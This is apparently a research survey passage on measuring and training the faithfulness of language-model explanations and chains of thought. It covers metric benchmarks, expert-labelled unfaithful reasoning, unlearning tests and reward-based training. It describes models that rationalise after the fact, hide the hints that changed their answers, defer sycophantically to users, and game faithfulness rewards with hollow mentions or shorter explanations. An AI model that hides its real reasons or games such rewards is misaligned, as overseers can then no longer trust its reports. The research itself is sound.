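Researchers usually can't find out how a model reached an answer, but they can sometimes set up a case where they know part of the process. They might plant a false belief that the model relies on, or choose a task whose answer reveals an intermediate step. An explanation that names a different belief or step is wrong, and a good faithfulness metric should give it a low score. This kind of test needs only pairs of explanations in which one is more faithful than the other, not full ground truth.

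Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced it in 2022 for explanations that score individual input words. If *u* is the faithful explanation, *v* the unfaithful one and *F* the metric, then

*D*(*F*) = *P*(*F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*) | *u* is more faithful than *v*).

Zaman and Srivastava propose estimating it by giving the metric 1 for each pair it ranks correctly, 0 for each pair it ranks the wrong way round and 0.5 for each tie, then averaging these scores. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. A score well below 0.5 means the metric tends to rank explanations backwards.

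Chan and colleagues made their unfaithful explanations by giving words random scores. The same method would not work for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation, and rejecting it would be little evidence that a metric can detect unfaithful ones.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava obtained realistic unfaithful explanations by editing what models treat as true, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies answer "No", but the first explains that Berlin is the capital and the second that London is. Each explanation is faithful to the copy that produced it and unfaithful to the other.

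The researchers then take one copy, say the Berlin one, and score both explanations for it with the metric. The explanations differ by a single word and support the same answer, so a metric can't separate them by length, style or agreement with the answer.

They built four tasks on this principle. The first is fact checking, with yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris. In the second, the model has to complete an analogy such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. It can get this right using the fact that both cities are capitals, or just the fact that each city is in its country. Editing the information about capitals in one copy of the model is meant to leave that copy with only the second method. The third task is to count the objects in a list that belong to a category, and the fourth is to combine several facts. The fourth is the hardest for a metric because the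 two explanations often share most of their reasoning.

The researchers tested seven metrics, mostly on explanations they had written themselves to match the edits. In each cell of the table, the first score is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to explanations written before the answer and to those written after it.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Several facts |
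|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
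| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No metric reliably beat chance on every task with both models, and none did so with either model on the task that combines several facts. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, scoring above the chance level of 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model. The difference was significant in five of them, but the score was never higher than 0.61.

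Replacing the reasoning with dots ranked about four in five pairs correctly when Qwen checked facts, but ranked nearly three in four incorrectly when Gemma did. Cutting the reasoning short shows a similar split. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a truncated text can be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may drop because the text is strange, regardless of how faithful the explanation was.

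In the table, replacing the reasoning with dots performs best overall only for Qwen, where it averages 0.58 across the four tasks. For Gemma it averages 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The published conclusion is still that it performs best overall. When the researchers tried four of the metrics on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, diagnosticity showed no consistent trend with size.

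#### Whether the edits worked

All of this depends on the edits succeeding. If the Berlin copy still relies on Paris being the capital, neither explanation is faithful to it. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. After a successful edit, the supposedly faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity of the two. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because those edits contradict very well-known facts.

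The analogy column, which contains the highest score in the table (CC-SHAP's 0.94), is therefore unreliable. Even when the check succeeds, it shows only that the model predicts a sentence about Berlin, not that it used Berlin to answer.

The main experiments also "edited" a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. The faithful explanation then repeats something the model has just read, so a metric might be responding to the repetition rather than to faithfulness. To check this, the researchers also used MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. Scores under the two methods correlated at 0.90 or above on the three tasks they could compare. However, word insertion and simulatability scored close to zero under both methods, and two such outliers can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. On fact checking with Qwen, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.82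 with prompt editing to 0.46 with MEMIT.

Explanations that Qwen wrote itself generally scored lower than the prepared ones. On the analogy and counting tasks, they often omitted the planted fact, which left the metric little to detect.

#### Yes-or-no scores and ties

The rows of near-zero scores are odd. Word insertion labels each explanation faithful or unfaithful, so the two explanations in a pair will often get the same label. The stated rule counts each such tie as 0.5, so a score of 0.00 would require the metric to rate the unfaithful explanation as more faithful in every pair. Reversing such a metric would make it perfect. More likely, the calculation counted ties as failures.

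This also matters for the paper's conclusion that continuous scores are better than yes-or-no ones. The researchers compared both versions of four metrics on Qwen, using the drop in the answer's probability as the continuous score. The continuous version scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by as much as 0.82 to 0.01. If ties counted as zero, much of that advantage comes from how rarely continuous scores tie. Continuous scores do let a metric rank pairs that a yes-or-no verdict can't separate, but the continuous versions still scored below 0.5 in five of the 16 comparisons.

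### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) presents BonaFide, a benchmark of tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate steps must have taken place. This approach avoids editing models.

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked to spell the capital of Australia backwards. It writes that the capital is Sydney, then answers "arrebnac". That is "Canberra" reversed, so the model must have used Canberra, and the written step is unfaithful. If it had written "Canberra" and given the same answer, the step would have been faithful, at least in naming the city. Asking only whether the capital's name has more than five letters would be a weaker test, because the answer is "yes" for both cities.

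BonaFide contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. The best metric reached an AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for individual steps. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain looks more suspicious to the metric than a randomly chosen faithful one:

AUROC = *P*(*s*ᵤ > *s*f) + ½ *P*(*s*ᵤ = *s*f),

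where *s*ᵤ and *s*f are the suspicion scores of the unfaithful and the faithful chain. As with diagnosticity, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is that the two chains usually answer different questions, so the metric has to produce scores that are comparable across questions. That is closer to how an auditor would use it.

An AUROC of 0.70 is well above chance but not much use for judging a single explanation. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful chains follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of faithful chains will correctly flag about 46% of unfaithful ones. In a set of 100 chains, 25 of them unfaithful, that means about 12 correct flags and 15 false ones. With an AUROC of 0.59 and the same false-alarm rate, the metric would flag only about 30% of unfaithful steps.

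Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) point out in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* that some metrics that alter the reasoning did worse than chance against labels of this kind. They found the same with labels from a very different source.

### Can experts see unfaithfulness in a text?

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought. Four models wrote them in answer to questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts marked over 300 as unfaithful and identified the steps at fault.

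Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so they look for visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. They divide these signs into two groups. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer first and then constructs steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the total, followed by selective explanation at 20%.

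The experts' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But high agreement was almost guaranteed, because the experts had already discussed their disagreements, cross-checked each other's work and discarded the cases they could not resolve. They could also agree on how a text reads without knowing what produced it.

About 58% of the unfaithful chains were in the spurious group, which mostly describes bad reasoning, though Shen and colleagues accept that a faulty chain can accurately record how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful chain with flawless reasoning is a worse problem, because an expert has no error to mark. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B chose option E on an algebra problem. When a hint pointed to B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

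Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against the labels. The best was usually a language model that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, this judge scored 77.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful chains that are flagged. The detector that adds a mistake to the reasoning scored 47.9, and random guessing scored 35.4. The judge's score is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears, because the judge and the experts read the same text and may respond to the same surface signs.

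The judge did worse on reasoning from stronger models. On TruthfulQA, its F1 score fell from 76.1 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shen and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning. Another explanation in some domains is that F1 drops when unfaithful chains are rare. On the algebra questions, for example, random guessing scored 40.7 for Qwen and 10.1 for GPT-4o-mini. But on TruthfulQA, guessing did equally well for Qwen and Gemini, so rarity can't explain the drop there.

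#### Wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning

When Angdembay and colleagues re-examined the released labels, they found that correctness accounts for a large part of them. The experts had marked the reasoning as unfaithful for 233 of 514 wrong answers (45%) but only 107 of 789 correct ones (14%). Shen and colleagues' own paper reports different counts, which work out at 52% and 23%, but the pattern is the same. (The codes in the benchmark's documentation were also the wrong way round until July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have confused the correct answers with the wrong ones.)

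None of the metrics that Angdembay and colleagues tried beat a baseline detector that uses only whether the answer is wrong, which reached an AUROC of 0.70. Only a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better, with 0.78. On wrong answers alone, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.83 on correct answers.

Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, for instance because they invent support for a guess. The experts may also have mistaken faulty arguments for unfaithful ones. The labels can't distinguish between these possibilities, and if the second is true, part of a detector's score would come from spotting errors rather than unfaithfulness.

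One metric ran backwards. It removes each step of the reasoning in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes:

score = (1/*T*) Σ |*P*(answer | all steps) − *P*(answer | all steps except *i*)|,

where *T* is the number of steps and the sum covers each step *i*. A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but the metric's AUROC was 0.35. Among correct answers, chains that the experts considered faithful averaged 0.23, and those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.41.

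Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so its answer barely changes, while a model relying on a made-up argument is less able to recover. The experts could also have misjudged which chains were post-hoc, but the same reversal appeared in chains where a hint had changed the answer, and those were labeled by experiment rather than by readers. The metric seems to measure how strongly the answer depends on the text, which is closer to causal than to explanatory faithfulness.

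### Making a model forget a reasoning step

After a sentence is removed from its reasoning, a model still has the knowledge that sentence expressed, which may be why its answer stays the same. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) remove that knowledge from the model. Zaman and Srivastava later used this test to defend reasoning that omits a hint.

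The procedure tests one sentence of the reasoning at a time. The researchers retrain a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, less probable, while penalising changes in how the copy handles sentences from other questions. The copy then answers the original question directly. The whole chain counts as faithful if forgetting at least one sentence changes the answer.

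Having the model answer directly, without reasoning first, keeps new reasoning from influencing the result. It also restricts the test to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and researchers have to assume that it reaches that answer the same way both times.

They tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on five data sets. The share of faithful chains ranged from 22.2% for Phi-3 on StrategyQA to 85.7% for Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and data set, unlearning a step changed the answer more often than adding a mistake to the text did. The models' new reasoning after unlearning also supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases that a language model judged.

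Tutek and colleagues regard the share as a lower bound because a model that loses one good route to an answer may use another, and because the unlearning may fail to remove what the model used.

#### Damage that looks like faithfulness

Retraining can also change an answer by damaging the model. Tutek and colleagues therefore tested each copy on 20 other questions from the same data set. On average, between 94.8% and 99.5% of those answers stayed the same. Scores on a broad exam benchmark of general knowledge hardly changed.

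Even slight damage adds up when one changed answer is enough. For Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, 95.9% of the other answers stayed the same after each step. A chain has about five steps, so if accidental changes were independent, the share of chains that would look faithful through damage alone is

1 − 0.959⁵ ≈ 0.19.

That is far below the measured 85.7%. But the question under study shares its subject with the forgotten sentence, so the damage could be greater for it than for the 20 others.

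Across models and data sets, the more thoroughly the unlearning suppressed a step, the more often the answer changed, with a correlation of 0.889. Tutek and colleagues also take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but heavier unlearning could produce the same pattern simply by damaging the model more.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues reported in 2026 that making a model unlearn irrelevant text also changes the measure, so a changed answer doesn't establish that the model had used the unlearned step. Researchers could correct for this as they do for sensitivity to commas, by measuring how often unlearning irrelevant text changes the answer and counting only the excess over that rate.

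Even a valid unlearning score would miss reasons that the chain leaves out, because the test can only remove knowledge that the chain states (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*).

Tutek and colleagues also asked people how strongly each reasoning step supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with how much probability the answer lost after the model unlearned the step. They conclude that faithful steps need not be plausible. But a noisy unlearning measure would also produce a weak correlation, so this result can't validate the measure.

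### Does improving one score improve the others?

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to score well on one should raise its scores on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with three small models and two data sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. For each question they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring chain. In half the runs they also trained it away from the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the model on the other metrics.

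| Metric used in training | Metric used afterwards | Runs with an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A test that alters the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Tests that alter the reasoning, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| A test that alters the reasoning | Another such test | 96 of 144 |

Surprisingly, improvements transferred less reliably among the tests that alter the reasoning than from those tests to the unlearning measure. The 96 improvements out of 144 are modest evidence of a common property, because chance alone would give about 72 and the runs share models and data. The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 across all metrics when training used both the best and worst chains and 0.013 when it used only the best, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

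Two of the tests seem to conflict. In 8 of 12 runs, training a model on the test that adds a mistake made it do worse on the paraphrase test. A model scores well on the first test by changing its answer when the text is altered, and on the second by keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that learns to react to every alteration will therefore do worse on the second.

Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of trained models by adding their weight changes. For Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, the score for cutting the reasoning short was 0.12 before training on that test and 0.15 after. Merging that model with one trained on the dots test raised the score to 0.38. The paraphrase score, which should be near zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. Anyone who reported only the first score would describe a threefold improvement in faithfulness.

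In one example of what the training can change, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a good way to improve health. It originally chose a spa trip, while reasoning that a spa trip might not do much for health in general. After training, it chose the spa trip and explained that the question stated that rest is good for health. Unlike the old reasoning, the new reasoning supports the answer. The metrics were supposed to establish whether it also describes how the model chose.

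Scores on different metrics could rise together because the metrics share a flaw. Cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with dots are both tests that give a model a higher score when it can't answer without its text, so training it to depend on that text would raise both scores even if the text became no more faithful. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the metrics is valid, and they doubt that people could check the metrics by reading the chains, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave in 2020.

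### From constructed cases to ordinary explanations

So far, researchers have had to use unusual questions to get reliable labels. The label for the Berlin explanation is reliable if the edit worked, but few users put a question about the capital of France to a model with planted beliefs. FaithCoT-Bench covers more ordinary questions, but its labels depend on how the reasoning looks.

Angdembay and colleagues tested directly whether constructed cases of unfaithful reasoning resemble the ones that experts identify. They constructed some cases by instructing models to choose an answer first and then write reasoning for it, and others by giving models a hint that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the reasoning. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each kind from the model's internal activity, then applied them to the chains of thought that experts had labelled.

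Classifiers trained on cases where a model was told to rationalise did not generalise to the expert labels, though the researchers had produced such cases with seven models. Classifiers trained on hints did generalise for some models and question sources, specifically to reasoning behind wrong answers. Telling a model to rationalise is a convenient way to create examples, but they may have little in common with what a model does unprompted. Because the expert labels are themselves in doubt, a classifier could also fail to match them because the labels are wrong.

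The kind of unfaithfulness also differs. In Causal Diagnosticity, the unfaithful explanation usually states a reason the model did not have, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its loan decisions usually left out religion. No pair in the fact-checking task has an omission like this, so even a metric with perfect diagnosticity there might miss an omitted factor.

Several of the more promising measures haven't been tested this way. Diagnosticity needs a separate score for each explanation, whereas CCT, Phi-CCT and Normalized Simulatability Gain score a whole group of explanations at once. Researchers could adapt the method by giving such a measure two groups of explanations, one written by the Berlin copy and one by the London copy, and checking which group scores higher. A measure that failed would be hard to trust on loan decisions, where honest and misleading explanations are much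 harder to tell apart than the names of two cities.

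## 2025 to 2026: training models to explain themselves more faithfully

No fixed set of examples can teach models to explain themselves faithfully in the way that good translations can teach them to translate, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model giving it. Suppose a data set includes the answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, with the explanation that the word "secretly" suggests concealment. That explanation is faithful if the model would have answered differently without the word, and unfaithful otherwise.

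Training also changes what influences a model's answers, so Cheah and colleagues argue that researchers can't reuse a fixed set of correct explanations, even for later stages of training the same model, and must take the training signal from the model's current behaviour. Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and improving each explanation after the model has written it.

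### Revising an explanation without retraining the model

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova had a model answer a question, explain its answer, and then revise the explanation up to three times. In one version, the model wrote a free-form criticism of its explanation before each revision. In another, the researchers gave it a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer. They identified these words using the model's own scores, its attention weights, or integrated gradients, a method that adds up the answer's sensitivity to each word as a blank input gradually becomes the real one.

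The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three data sets, ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. The rates below are the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations did not mention, averaged over models and data sets.

| Explanation | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 attempts | 49.74% |
| Revised after free-form criticism | 47.58% |
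| Revised with five words the model chose | 37.23% |
| Revised with five words from integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Revised with five words from attention weights | 36.02% |

The first revision produced most of the improvement. But the improvement was measured with the 2023 version of the counterfactual test, which doesn't penalise an explanation for naming irrelevant words. A ComVE question is two short sentences, so five words can cover much of it. The explanations also grew longer with each revision.

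The words the model chose itself worked almost as well as those chosen by the technical methods. Wang and Atanasova see this as evidence that models can identify what matters to their answers. But any list of prominent words might have helped. Giving the model five random words would test this, as would scoring the revised explanations with Phi-CCT.

A system can also use the important words while it writes the explanation. Yuan, Sun and colleagues introduced one such system, G-TEx, in 2024, and Sun includes it in a doctoral thesis. G-TEx first highlights influential input words. It then uses a graph neural network, which processes items together with the links between them, to encode the highlights and guide the model that writes the explanation. Unlike revision, this requires an extra component and further training.

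Wang and Atanasova compare the best published rates for G-TEx with their own best results using attention weights. Adding the rates for the same models before revision makes the comparison look quite different:

| Data set | G-TEx, after training | Revision method, before | Revision method, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 87.17% | 70.33% | 44.39% |
| ECQA | 43.42% | 42.02% | 24.32% |
| e-SNLI | 33.25% | 22.44% | 18.21% |

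The unrevised explanations already had lower rates than those from G-TEx on all three data sets, so revision accounts for only part of the difference. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the inserted words and data splits may differ. The G-TEx figures also don't measure how much the highlights helped, which would require comparing them with the same model's rate without highlights.

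*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revises both the explanation and the prompt that requests it. An explanation scores high if contradicting its content shifts the model's prediction. The paper reports consistent improvements on three data sets. But the score has the same weakness as the earlier test that edits an explanation to support another answer, because a model may follow whatever its prompt asserts.

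### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Revising an explanation does nothing for the next one the model writes. Cheah and colleagues tried to change the model itself by turning the counterfactual test into a reward. Let *I* be 1 if an insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise.

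During training, the model sees the altered question and its own answer, and writes 16 explanations. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*,

where *r̄* is the average reward and *s* the standard deviation. Explanations with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If all 16 explanations omit an influential word, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that example.

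The mix of examples matters because most insertions don't change the answer. If only one in ten did, a model that never mentioned any insertion would get the reward 90% of the time. Cheah and colleagues therefore used a mix in which half of the insertions change the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them gets an average reward of 0.5. On balanced data, a model that mentions 83% of the insertions that change the answer and 17% of the others has a Phi-CCT of 0.66.

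They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions. Some models learned from random adjectives and adverbs filtered for naturalness. Others learned from suggestions that always favoured a wrong option, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

#### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised learning to train separate copies to respond "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. This tests whether a model can detect an influence, while the reward trains it to disclose the influence in its explanation.

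The paper's text gives the same scores for suggestions under both methods, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, but its tables give those scores only for reinforcement learning. In the tables, Qwen's detection scores are 0.592 for suggestions and 0.552 for random words. Llama's detection scores are harder to trust, because the rows for the two kinds of training appear to be swapped and every training score is identical to the corresponding test score. If the rows are swapped, Llama's detection scores are 0.623 for suggestions and 0.667 for random words.

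Models that had learned to detect influences still failed to disclose them when asked for an explanation. They often wrote something generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision. Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches detection but not disclosure. The format may be partly responsible. These models had been trained to write only one word, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this made the models' explanations end early.

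Reinforcement learning improved disclosure considerably. Each cell below gives Phi-CCT before and after training.

| Model and training material | Same kind of insertion | Same kind, new data sets | Other kind of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 | 0.038 → 0.057 |
| Llama, suggestions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 | 0.048 → 0.178 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 | 0.058 → 0.069 |
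| Qwen, suggestions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 | 0.210 → 0.208 |

Performance on the new data sets, ComVE and StrategyQA, depended on the kind of insertion. Disclosure of suggestions transferred very well for Qwen and moderately for Llama, but the models trained on random words scored below 0.1 on random words in the new data sets.

Training on one kind of insertion, random words or suggestions, did little to improve disclosure of the other. The one clear gain on the original data sets was Llama's rise to 0.178. Cheah and colleagues write that this model was trained on random words and tested on suggestions, and they take its score as a hint that it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But their table shows that it was trained on suggestions and tested on random words. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 on suggestions, so the result they interpret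 isn't in their data.

#### What the reward can miss

A model could learn to disclose suggestions without using any information about how it reached its answer. Every suggestion favours a wrong option, so if the model's answer matches the suggestion, the suggestion probably changed the answer. Both are in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so it could score highly by mentioning the suggestion whenever they match. The same rule would work on any new data set with similar suggestions. Random words offer no such clue, which may be why disclosing them transferred poorly.

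The reward also does not depend on how the explanation uses the word. In one example, a colleague's suggestion changed Qwen's answer from "no" to "maybe". After training, the model gave an ordinary argument for "maybe" and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the reward, although it presents the colleague as someone who happens to agree rather than as the reason for the answer.

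In another example, the model must predict what Remy, who is hurrying to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into one option made the model choose a different one, about making sure that the directions were accurate. A trained model explained that Remy would *not* worry about accuracy or about being organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the model's answer, but it received full reward because it contains the word "tutorially".

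Cheah and colleagues checked for two cruder tricks, copying more of the prompt and shortening the explanations. The trained models did not copy more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an influence, but their explanations became shorter, particularly when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word, but they give readers less information.

#### Labels that go out of date

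Before training, the researchers labeled which insertions were influential, and they kept those labels throughout. Suppose "secretly" changed the original model's answer about Jordan, but halfway through training the model answers "to take credit" with or without the word. Under the old label, an explanation that cites "secretly" still earns the reward, even though the word no longer affects the answer, and an accurate explanation that omits it does not.

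Cheah and colleagues warn that scores may have risen partly because the models' answers drifted towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift or any change in the models' accuracy on the tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the trained model's current answers or the original model's. If it used the original model's answers, a high score would show that the trained model can explain the original model.

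As a remedy, they propose retesting every insertion as the model changes and rebalancing the examples each time. Training each model already took about 60 hours on one graphics card, and this would add to that time.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the model predictable

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a chain of thought if it helps another model, the simulator, predict what the first model would answer to a changed question. This reward doesn't depend on finding a particular word.

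In their main experiments, the original question *x* contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question *x*′ doesn't. The model writes reasoning *r* and answer *y* for the original, and gives answer *y*′ to the changed question. If *g* is the simulator's prediction, the reasoning counts as faithful when

*g*(*x*, *r*, *y*, *x*′) = *y*′.

If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state plainly that the cue influenced it, and has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely, by minimising

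*L* = −*R* [log *p*(successful text) + 0.4 log(1 − *p*(failed text))].

The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

A model could make itself look honest by blaming the cue every time, so Hase and Potts score the results with

G-mean = √[recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If the model's explanations attribute every answer to the cue, the false-alarm rate is 100% and the G-mean is zero.

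With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, recall on entailment questions rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four data sets. A second simulator that was given only the answers performed about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. This comparison also guards against the shortcut available in Cheah and colleagues' experiment, because the second simulator could also detect when an answer matched a suggestion.

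One question came from a woman who had eaten the last doughnut although her husband had said he wanted it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, saying that eating it was rude but minor. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The training made the model more open about deferring to her but didn't make it defer less, which isn't a goal of the method.

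Prompting achieved much less than training. For Qwen3-235B, describing the simulation test worked better than asking for exhaustive or faithful reasoning, but training still beat the best prompt by 25 points. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in about two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while with rewriting it was 133, so more faithful reasoning doesn't have to be longer.

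#### Where the training stops working

The improvement was much smaller for cues against an option than for cues in favour of one. Training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against, such as a comment labelling an option "INCORRECT". The cues against an option still changed 18% of the model's answers, so it had plenty of influence to disclose. Hase and Potts suspect that the gain was small because the model has difficulty with negation.

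Hase and Potts also trained models on general follow-up questions, which might ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or about "least" instead of "most". They kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. The gains were small. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on entailment questions and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice. On two other sets, predictions improved because the answers became easier to predict, and on MMLU they didn't improve.

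Training on cues didn't help with general follow-up questions either, or vice versa. Some transfer would be likely if the models had learned to observe their own decisions, so the results fit better with a narrower skill of recognising persuasive cues and reporting when they mattered. That skill is still useful to someone looking for such cues, and it seems to improve with model size. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both had a G-mean of about 35% on new cues before training, and reached 61% and 70% respectively afterwards.

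### Training for agreement between answers and explanations

Researchers can train a model so that the same input words drive its answer and its explanation, without planting a cue or changing the question. CC-SHAP measures this match, but it takes more than four minutes per example, which is too slow for training. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used faster methods to build a collection of about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. Their main method, LIME, hides different parts of the input and fits a simple formula to the effects on the output.

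For each question, a model wrote five explanations. The researchers ranked the input words by their importance to the answer and to each explanation, then paired the explanation whose ranking best matched the answer's with the one whose ranking matched it least. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

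On ECQA, training Llama 3.1 8B on the contrast between good and bad explanations raised its average rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107. The model evidently needed the contrast to learn what made an explanation good. But the gains were modest, and on Qwen2.5-7B the score for the worst of the five explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

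A bigger problem is that a model trained with one measure of word importance improved mainly on that measure. Admoni and colleagues also used a gradient-based measure, and the two measures picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time. The researchers call the agreement between the measures moderate, but chance would also give 20%, since there were five explanations to choose from. The measures' top three explanations overlapped by about 60%, which is also what chance would give if that figure is the average share in common. At least one of the measures is therefore a poor guide to which explanation relies on the same words as the answer.

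The labels also come from the model before training, as in Cheah and colleagues' experiment, and different words may influence the trained model's answers. Admoni and colleagues accept this approximation because recalculating word importance throughout training would take a lot of compute and might make training unstable.

#### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training models to be consistent with themselves. Standard training scores each answer separately, but some faults are visible only when several answers are compared. A reply that flatters a user may look reasonable until someone sees the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion. The paper proposes maximising

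ordinary performance + λ *E*[φ],

where φ is 0 if a set of related outputs is consistent and −1 if it isn't, *E* denotes the average, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

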